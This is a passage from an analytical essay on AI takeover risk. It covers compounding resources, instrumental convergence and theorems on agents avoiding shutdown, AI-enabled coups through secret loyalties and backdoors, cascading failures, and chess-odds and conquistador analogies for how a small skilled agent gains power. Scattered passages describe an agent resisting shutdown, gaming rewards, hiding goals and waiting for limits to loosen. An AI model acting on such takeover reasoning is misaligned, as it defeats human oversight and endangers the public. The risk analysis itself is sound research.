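The agent in the earlier example has skill 10 and resources 2. The most harm it can do equals the smaller of the two numbers, and a catastrophe begins at 8. Suppose its resources grow by 25 percent a month while its skill stays the same.

| Months elapsed | Resources | Ceiling of harm | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Resources |
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | Resources |
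| 6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Resources |
| 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Resources |
| 8 | 11.9 | 10.0 | Skill |

The agent's resources pass 8 in the seventh month, so a catastrophe becomes possible while resources still limit what the agent can do. They pass 10 in the eighth month, and from then on they are no longer the limit. The agent can do still more if it spends some of its resources on computing that makes it more skilled.

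If an agent's resources grow 25 percent a month, an agent that starts with 1 unit instead of 2 reaches 10 only about three months later. Slowing the growth causes a much longer delay. At 5 percent a month, an agent that starts with 2 units needs 33 months to reach 10. If people found and removed a fifth of the agent's resources at the end of every month, they would cancel growth of 25 percent, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. So if an agent's resources can grow, regular checks on what it actually controls matter more than occasional decisions about its access.

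The 25 percent figure is invented, and the real disagreement is over whether resources would compound at all. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which summarizes the usual case for extinction risk, points out that intelligence is only one of many things that help in gaining power, and that AI systems may lack the others. The usual case assumes that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh any disadvantage in starting resources, but AI Impacts knows of no reason why it must.

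There may also be less room for improvement than the argument's supporters assume. No machine can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, and a brilliant designer cannot make a fork twice as good as existing ones. AI Impacts leaves open how much room there is in the activities that bring power. It also notes that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals and can do things no individual can, so supporters need to explain why corporations haven't taken over. One possible explanation is that corporations are made up of people who can refuse orders or quit, a weakness an AI might not have.

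### Why almost any goal might lead to power

An agent that could take all these steps would also need a reason to. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. The standard example is staying in operation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Money, tools, information and influence over others are also useful for most goals.

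Carlsmith built the idea into a longer argument about what will happen by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it in six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
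4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Limits on access are mainly relevant to the fifth, since they would have to stop an agent from succeeding after it had begun to seek power. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth. It suggests that agents with many different goals will be tempted to seek power, and that a developer will struggle to find a useful goal that power would not help an agent achieve.

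### The theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. Its agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. A small decision tree shows the reasoning.

```
start ──┬── shut down ──────── Off
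        │
        └── stay on ─────┬──── A
                         └──── B
```

The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. If the rewards are 3 for Off, 2 for A and 1 for B, the agent shuts down. But these rewards can be arranged among the three states in six ways, and Off gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, the best policy is to stay on and go to A or B. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of two, it would be the best choice in 99 percent of the arrangements.

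The general result compares the options that two actions leave open. Suppose the options available after staying on include a copy of those available after shutting down, with the states relabeled, and the agent cannot reach either set by another route. Then, however rewards are assigned to states, at least as many ways of rearranging those rewards among the states favor staying on as favor shutting down. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

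Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward an agent could expect from there if it acted optimally, taken over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R$ is the total reward under the best policy, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The point where the agent chooses between A and B has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

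"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its result to the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but the scores are assigned at random, most scoring systems still make it optimal to avoid being eaten straight away, because being eaten leaves only one possible future. The tendency to keep options open can also make an agent careful. In a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break it immediately, since a broken vase removes options.

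The theorem covers optimal policies in finite settings, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to those systems. But they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

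### What the theorem shows about trained systems

Carlsmith's argument needs agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks the theorem falls well short of this, because it supports only a preference for keeping options open. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might likewise find power useful and still reject most ways of getting it.

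He also tests the theorem's method of counting. Suppose engineers replace the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten end states in the tree above, it contains the best one in 10 of 12 cases, so by the same reasoning most agents will go there. Either engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same and ignore their number. In the latter case, we may not be able to infer much about the agent from the number of states it can reach by staying on either.

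Thorstad's most important objection for trained systems is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. The agent that values Off at 3 shuts down, even though four of the six arrangements would have kept it running. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of those four instead. Thorstad compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make his preference a matter of luck. Training likewise pushes a system toward some goals and away from others, and the theorem doesn't account for training.

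The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion from decision theory. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his result as a set of biases toward certain choices, with no guarantees. One is a bias toward choices that leave more choices later. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might remove options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Carlsmith had written that power is useful "almost by definition". Gallow replies that if power simply means the ability to get what one wants at no cost, then of course it is useful, but this isn't very interesting.

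*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to earlier versions of both papers and tries to preserve what is right in the idea. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes its expected utility, and treats its goals as random to represent complete ignorance about them. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. Under these assumptions, the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands its options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it.

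Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that dreads a single outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

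This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because an agent that can bring about nearly anything can satisfy nearly any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying. It may predict little about agents in a world where even the most powerful have rivals.

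The case for limits on access is significantly stronger if an agent is more tempted to take control when it has a real chance of succeeding. Keeping its resources low and its chance of getting caught high would then weaken its motive as well as its means. But this protection lasts only while the limits hold, and an agent that expects them to loosen may wait until they do.

### Whether the agent wants more than it was given

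The case against relying on access limits therefore depends most on the premise that the agent wants more than people gave it. An agent that is good at making money or persuading people won't use those skills to gain resources if it wants nothing beyond the email account it was given.

Training has produced unwanted goals in some simple cases. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. He doubts that such failures will grow into a desire to disempower humanity, because both agents were very simple and language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told only to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not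 and explained why.

That answer shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it. It is weaker evidence about how an agent with tools will act after months of learning to get results, when each step toward more resources may look reasonable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains why training might not remove the tendency to seek power. Developers can penalize power-seeking when they see it, but gaining resources often helps with the task, so training may reward an agent for doing it in ways they don't notice.

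Useful agents may not need such strong desires. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which have their own goals but do not pursue them without limit, and are probably more valuable to their owners as a result. If customers want AI agents that are similarly restrained, developers have a commercial reason to build them.

But some customers will ask for more. AI Impacts also imagines an AI whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue, which could be valuable to the company for some time. That agent would seek money it doesn't yet have even if nothing went wrong in training, because its owner told it to increase revenue.

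## The case that access to destructive assets is itself the danger

People who hold the third view think that an AI system able to trigger an asset that could kill millions of people is a hazard, whether or not the system is clever, misaligned or ambitious. A smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast is a nuisance in a kitchen. If somebody wired the same detector to a nuclear missile, a false alarm could destroy a city, even though the detector would be no more intelligent than before and would still have no goals.

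Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm people. A system without ill will might pursue a badly specified objective, meet conditions that its training did not cover, or do exactly what a malicious user asks. They do not estimate how likely this is. They also warn that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much easier than showing it could end humanity.

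An AI system with access to a destructive asset could cause a catastrophe by mistake, on the orders of someone who wants one, or through its interactions with other automated systems. Any of these could happen even if someone proved that AI agents will never seek power.

### The arithmetic of an unlikely mistake

Even a small chance of error can matter a lot when an asset is destructive enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an asset can kill 100 million people and the system in charge of it has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of using it wrongly. Nobody would die in almost every year, but the long-run average would be 10,000 deaths a year.

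A small yearly chance of wrongful use also adds up. If that chance is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful use in $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Yearly chance of wrongful use | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 39% |

The number of assets matters in the same way. If a hundred separate assets each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of being used wrongfully, the chance of at least one wrongful use in 50 years would again be about 39 percent.

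Nobody knows the true rate for any real system, and it would be hard to find out. An engineer relying only on a spotless record would need about 30,000 years of operation to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000. Simulations can cover those years quickly, but they leave out whatever their designers failed to imagine.

### Errors that nobody foresees

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of why such errors persist. He thought that some systems are prone to disaster because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Their parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee, and one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene.

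Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the cooling system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. He called accidents like this "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

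Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied Perrow's idea to weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. He expected such a weapon to perform well in normal use, perhaps better than a person, but to fail badly in situations its programmers had not anticipated. Testing would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can check. Enemies would also try to hack or trick it.

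Scharre wrote before modern language models, which cope with unfamiliar situations much better than the software he had in mind. That probably makes failures less common, but it does not make the remaining ones easier to predict. His argument depends mainly on what happens after a failure begins.

He defines a system's *damage potential* as the harm it could do before a human operator could correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. Suppose a weapon can strike once a minute and carries 40 rounds, and a software fault makes it choose the wrong targets.

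| What the operator can do | Wrong strikes by one weapon | Wrong strikes by 100 weapons with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each strike in advance | up to 1 | up to 100 |
| Watch, and stop the weapon after five minutes | 5 | 500 |
| Neither watch nor stop it | 40 | 4,000 |

The first row assumes the operator wrongly approves one strike, sees the result and refuses the next. An operator who approves everything without looking would do no better than one who cannot intervene.

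The last column matters most for a catastrophe. Scharre worried that copies of a weapon would share a fault and fail together, possibly with many of them firing on their own side. People also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones at different times.

Putting many weapons under one model's control can make each accident far deadlier without changing the average number of deaths. Suppose 100 officers each control one weapon that can kill a million people, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per year of firing it wrongly. Expected deaths are 10,000 a year, and nearly every accident involves a single weapon. If one model controls all 100 weapons and has the same yearly chance of an error that fires them all, expected deaths are the same, but the first accident kills 100 million people. A country might recover from losing a million people, but it is much less clear that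 it could recover from losing 100 million.

Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing* that accidents with computerized early-warning systems produced numerous near-miss nuclear crises during the Cold War. These computers were dangerous even without the ability to launch weapons, because people were ready to act on what they reported. The cases are evidence that machines make errors near nuclear weapons, but also that people caught those errors in time.

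The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) adds that autonomous weapons could fail in ways that the usual methods of assigning responsibility do not handle well. The threat of punishment by a court gives commanders a reason to be careful, but care is of limited use against behavior they could not have predicted.

### Obedient machines in the wrong hands

A machine that works perfectly can still do great harm when someone misuses it. The user supplies the goal and the plan, so the system doesn't need its own goals or much autonomy. Stuxnet, a computer worm with no goals of its own, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant.

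*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme version, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize a state. It starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers to carry weapons, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of them can refuse. If machines could do all this work, a dictator would not need to persuade anyone. The paper describes three ways this could help someone take power.

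- *Singular loyalty* means that the machines openly obey one person. A head of state might insist that military robots put his commands first, whatever the law says. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about this, but think that competition with rivals could rush them.
- *Secret loyalty* means that the machines seem to serve the public while they covertly serve somebody else. The head of an AI company could have its systems build the same hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on again until one generation reached the army. Researchers have already built small demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.
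- *Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most advanced systems. They could use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into robots that the army already owns.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, provided the other forces stayed out of it, so the plotters might not need the whole army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over the systems that control an automated military, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyberattacks. A backdoor in software that every robot shares could give plotters control of all the robots at once, whereas an officer who wants a human regiment to join a coup has to win over many people, any of whom might report him.

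*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers, who start without an army, get unrestricted use of their company's newest system before anyone outside has seen it. Without oversight, they gradually begin to use it for their own ends.

Alignment offers little protection here, and may even help the plotters. According to Davidson and colleagues, the risk exists whether or not people learn to align AI, because they could align a system to one person rather than to the public. Plotters would find an obviously misaligned system less attractive because they could not rely on it. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that if society is so fragile that a hostile AI could easily take it over, an obedient AI could also take it over for its creator.

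A coup could also lead to the danger the second view describes. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, an online forum post about the report, argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the job and cannot easily have humans supervise it. If the system turned out to be misaligned, the plotter would already have removed everyone who might have stopped it. Davidson and colleagues also think such a coup might succeed for a while before the AI systems took power for themselves.

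This route to a coup still depends on the AI's skill. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, together with robots able to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the systems of 2025. A loyal but clumsy robot army would be of little use to someone plotting a coup. The coup argument therefore shows that access can be dangerous without misalignment, but not that it is dangerous at every level of skill.

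Davidson and colleagues propose limits on people as well as machines. They want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and outside experts to audit them for secret loyalties. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. But some would be hard for one person to remove, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never attempt a coup.

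### Failures that spread between systems

Automated systems can together cause damage that none of them would cause alone. The best-studied example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by about 9 percent and regained most of the loss within the hour.

US regulators concluded that one large investor had started the fall by using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the US stock market. The program sold at a pace of 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume. This made the selling program sell faster, even though few real buyers were left.

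Prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had added to the pressure. But nobody had set out to crash the market, and the selling program did what its users had told it to. A test of that program in a quiet market would have found nothing wrong.

An automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. Exchanges then canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The crash is a good model of how automated systems can worsen one another's behavior, but not of how such an episode would end if they controlled weapons, because nobody can undo a missile strike.

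AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes a much larger failure of this kind. In it, a society hands more and more of its work to automated systems until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. When a shock comes, such as a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, a few systems misbehave. The disturbance pushes others into conditions unlike those they were trained for, so they fail too, and frightened people make things worse.

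In Christiano's story, some of the systems have learned to seek influence, and they stop cooperating once they have more to gain from the collapse. But the chain of failures could happen even if no system sought influence, just as blackouts already spread through power grids that have no goals.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that AI might make such chains more likely because systems that share a model, data or instructions may make the same error at the same time, and the connections between institutions can then spread it. No AI has to direct the process or even keep running, since one action may start a series of failures that continues by itself. They insist that anyone who predicts such a chain should say what starts it, how it spreads and why the usual barriers don't stop it. Christiano answers these questions only in outline, so his essay is better evidence that the danger is possible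 than that it is likely.

Shared faults also make safety arrangements look stronger than they are. Suppose two safeguards protect an asset, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in 10,000. If the same model runs both and one flaw defeats both, the chance is about 1 in 100. Over 50 years, the shared flaw raises the risk from 0.5 percent to 39 percent, although an inspector would count two safeguards in either case.

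### Why the factors should not be multiplied

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against summarizing a system's capability, autonomy and access by scoring each from 0 to 1 and multiplying the scores, because a zero for any factor makes the product zero. Anyone who uses such a formula has to show that every factor is necessary for the kind of harm in question.

Two hypothetical systems show the problem with multiplying the scores. An adviser that cannot act by itself might score 0.9 for capability, 0.9 for access to secret information and 0 for autonomy. Its product is 0, even if generals start a war on its mistaken advice. A crude alarm wired to a missile might score 0.01 for capability and 1 for both autonomy and access. Its product is 0.01, far below the 0.125 of an office assistant that scores 0.5 on all three, though most people would consider the alarm more dangerous.

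Sienicki and Sienicki list different factors for different routes. Autonomy and strategic skill are on the list for a misaligned agent acting alone but not on the short list for misuse, where a person can supply both. The lists have no weights or numbers, so an investigator can use them to decide what to look for but not to rank one system above another.

The same warning applies to the earlier illustration in which harm equals skill or resources, whichever is smaller. Under that rule, a system with no skill can do no harm. This is reasonable for harm that takes planning, but wrong for an accident with a weapon that needs only a signal to set it off. The most harm such an accident can do depends on the weapon alone, and the system's skill affects only how often the accident happens.

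### Comparing machines with the people they would replace

People with access to terrible weapons also make mistakes, and some have bad intentions. Scharre accepts this, and notes that soldiers sometimes commit deliberate atrocities, which a machine might not. He also points out that autopilots have made flying safer. The machine should therefore be compared with whoever would otherwise do the job. If human officers had a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of wrongly using the asset that can kill 100 million people, and a machine had a 1-in-10,000 chance, a government that refused the machine on principle would be accepting 20,000 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000.

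This is a good objection to Stix and colleagues' blanket rejection of direct AI control of nuclear weapons. But the machine has to be compared with the whole system of people it would replace. Several people usually have to act before a very destructive weapon fires, and any of them may hesitate or refuse. A machine that errs less often than each officer could still be worse than all of them together, especially if it repeats one error across every weapon. Even if the machine made fewer errors, we would still need to know who could order it to attack.

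Supporters of AI control might answer that careful engineering and good alignment can make the remaining risk very small. There is some evidence that organizations can run dangerous technology safely. The US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, for example, have excellent safety records despite their complexity. Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations* credit the Navy's habits, such as deferring to whoever knows most, learning from failures, and moving authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed this approach as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

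The Navy's record is a problem for Perrow because it suggests that complicated systems need not have frequent disasters. It gives less support to replacing the crew, because the habits that researchers praise belong to people who can question an order or notice something odd. Ding thinks that both theories are too narrow, and that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software also contribute to accidents. A disciplined crew may not be able to make up for a fault that a contractor introduced years earlier.

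Good alignment would help prevent some errors and, depending on whose wishes the system follows, some misuse. A system that refused unlawful orders would be a serious obstacle to a coup. But it would have to keep refusing even when the person giving the orders controlled its training, and outsiders would need a way to check this. Until they can, one reason to deny AI systems access to destructive assets is that access is easier to check than goals.

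A third objection is that access without skill achieves little, though it can still be dangerous. How far this holds depends on the asset. An army needs supplies, intelligence and coordination, so an incompetent commander may do more damage to his own side than to anyone else. A weapon that is already aimed and fueled needs only the command to fire, because other people have done the skilled work. The case for refusing access is therefore strongest for assets that take little further skill to use, and weaker for forces that someone has to organize and lead.

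Some people who worry about extinction doubt that an AI's access to weapons would ever determine whether humanity survives. They reason that an AI its operators can still stop is not the kind that could kill everyone, and that one the operators can't stop could have obtained weapons for itself. They add that some humans would probably survive even if every nuclear weapon were fired. These are fair reasons not to treat access to weapons as the only source of extinction risk, but they don't account for an AI that people could have stopped if it had not been armed. They are also weak objections to refusing access, since a war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived.

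## How far skill can make up for missing resources

Limiting a clever agent's resources can keep it harmless only if skill is a bad substitute for money, machines and allies. The two simple rules for harm in the earlier illustration, min(skill, resources) and √(skill × resources), differ on this point. Nobody has measured the trade-off for a catastrophe. Chess, the Spanish conquests and tests of AI systems provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

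### Chess with missing pieces

When two chess players are badly matched, the stronger one can give "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game. The weaker player then has less skill but more material, so the results show how much extra material it takes to offset a gap in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14, a program much stronger than any human.

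Chess ratings predict how unequal such a contest is. A player rated $D$ points below an opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

points per game. titotal's own rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's about 3,549, so with all the pieces on the board titotal could expect roughly one win in 1.3 million games.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
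| Knight | A few | Lost them all |
| Rook | About 50 | One win |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins |
| Queen | 10 | Lost only one |

titotal won with the extra queen by playing safely and exchanging pieces. In the usual count, where a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, titotal started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, it would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

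An extra rook helped much less, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. A government that has far more resources than a rogue AI but needs months to mobilize them might have the same problem.

titotal concluded that some imbalances are too large for any intelligence to overcome, and that an AI might face one if people caught it early. But Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for testing this. As readers pointed out in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a forum discussion of the experiment, Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect opponent. It will not set a trap that a perfect player would see through, even when a player rated 1,100 would fall for it. One reader compared it to an AI that wants to take over the world but never tries to trick a laboratory,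 because it assumes that the staff are as clever as it is.

Human experts do set such traps. The same readers noted that grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reached a 2,500 rating on a chess website while deliberately giving away his queen in every game.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, another very strong program, to play with missing pieces. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and a fellow developer, describes the training. A version of Leela plays 100,000 to 500,000 games with a piece missing against a program that imitates human players. Leela learns which moves people are likely to miss and steers toward positions where they go wrong.

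The new engines do far better than Stockfish did. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reported Nakamura's matches. Most of the other results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Joel Benjamin's match is from a Vietnamese news report, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. "Fast" means about three minutes for each player plus a second or two per move, and "slow" means at least an hour.

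| Engine's handicap | Human opponents | Speed | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Fast | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Fast | 44.5–14.5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Fast | 14–20 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | Slow | 22–9 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Slow | 3.5–4.5 |

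Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, had a losing record on his first day. All the other grandmasters and international masters who tried the queen-for-knight handicap at that speed lost more games than they won. In the slow games in Jerusalem, nobody beat the engine without playing at 97 percent accuracy or higher, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90 percent. A large advantage in material was therefore not enough for a player who made a few ordinary mistakes.

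Humans also did much better with more time to think. Without a rook, the engine performed like a player rated about 2,900 in fast games and about 2,300 in slow ones, although it moved quickly in both. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, a human needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even in slow games if the engine lacks a rook, and about 2,600 if it lacks a knight. The extra time was therefore worth about 600 points to the humans, three times as much as having the engine give up a rook instead of a knight.

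Awonder Liang also did worse against the knight-odds engine when the games were faster. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he won one game, drew seven and lost six, and all six losses came in the ten fastest games. If conflicts with AI are at all similar, a rule that makes an agent wait for approval may protect people better than a modest cut in its budget.

A handicap that works against one version of an engine may not work against the next. In March 2024 an ordinary version of the chess engine Leela, playing without a knight, lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that by that November, a version trained for the handicap had won 14 games, drawn two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The opponents and time limits differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable,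 but the improvement came from better training rather than extra pieces.

There is still a point where skill stops helping. No chess program can checkmate with only a king, for example. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, lost repeatedly to the engine when it played without its queen. When it had a queen but no bishops or knights, he beat it within about 40 minutes of play. He explained that superhuman search is worth much less when there is little to search. Late in the game, the engine had so few possible moves that he could check them all.

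In chess, skill can make up for a surprising amount of missing material, but once enough is gone, the more skilled player has too few options left for skill to matter.

### What a chessboard leaves out

The main reason to think that chess understates what skill can achieve is that an agent in the world may be able to persuade its opponent's supporters to change sides, and to buy or otherwise gain new resources. A chess engine can't win over enemy pieces, and it can gain material only by promoting pawns. Several readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* added that a clever agent with few resources would hide, make allies and collect resources until the odds improved, rather than start an open fight.

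Speed also matters less in chess than in the real world, because chess players take turns. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could take many actions before anyone responded to the first.

Some differences favor the humans, however. Governments can change the rules when they are losing, which the titled players could not do. The readers argued over Operation Bernhard, a Nazi scheme to forge British banknotes. One thought enough forged money could have wrecked the economy. Another answered that the government could have issued new notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's savings. People can also turn off a computer, which would count as cheating in a chess match.

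Luck also matters more outside chess. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year, and someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would hardly do better. In a single contest with many unpredictable events, the more skilled side may lose through bad luck.

As titotal accepts, we can't use a chess result to work out how many computers or soldiers correspond to a queen. It does show that an early test can badly underestimate how far skill can make up for missing resources, because the first engine people tried was not designed to play with missing pieces.

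### Small armies and large empires

In a 2020 essay, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described three cases in which a small group overpowered a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and held the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, used a small fleet to seize ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

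None of the conquistadors was superhuman. Kokotajlo thinks modest advantages in technology and experience were enough for them, so an AI might not need an enormous lead either. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum essay about how AI could disempower humanity, similarly argues that the Spanish fought with ordinary attacks and sieges, but had a few large advantages that upset the delicate political balance on which Aztec power rested.

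The historian Matthew Restall, in his 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stresses how much local allies and disease helped the invaders. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of the Aztec capital, alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Smallpox had already swept through the capital and killed an emperor. Pizarro reached the Inca empire just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, which had probably started because disease killed their father.

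The help from smallpox was luck rather than skill, so it weakens the precedent. Afonso's case avoids this problem because the people he fought had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese.

The local allies are harder to interpret. Cortés's 500 men did not conquer Mexico by themselves, but he gained those allies only after he landed, through diplomacy and a victory or two that made him worth joining. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and then recruited most of his soldiers with promises of gold. Anyone who judged the danger by what Cortés brought ashore would have badly underestimated it.

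Cortés still needed people willing to fight the Aztecs. An AI could exploit rivalries between countries or companies in the same way, but it would have much less opportunity to do so if they agreed in advance not to use it against one another.

We also remember these expeditions because they succeeded. Narváez led a later one to Florida, where about 300 men marched inland and only four survived. A fair estimate of what a small, skilled force can do should include the failed expeditions. The men also had ships, steel and horses, so even the successful cases don't separate the effect of skill from that of equipment.

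### What tests of AI systems have found

Cortés got his army through persuasion, and persuasion is also important if, as Patel believes, power comes mostly from authority and trust. In a June 2026 paper, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

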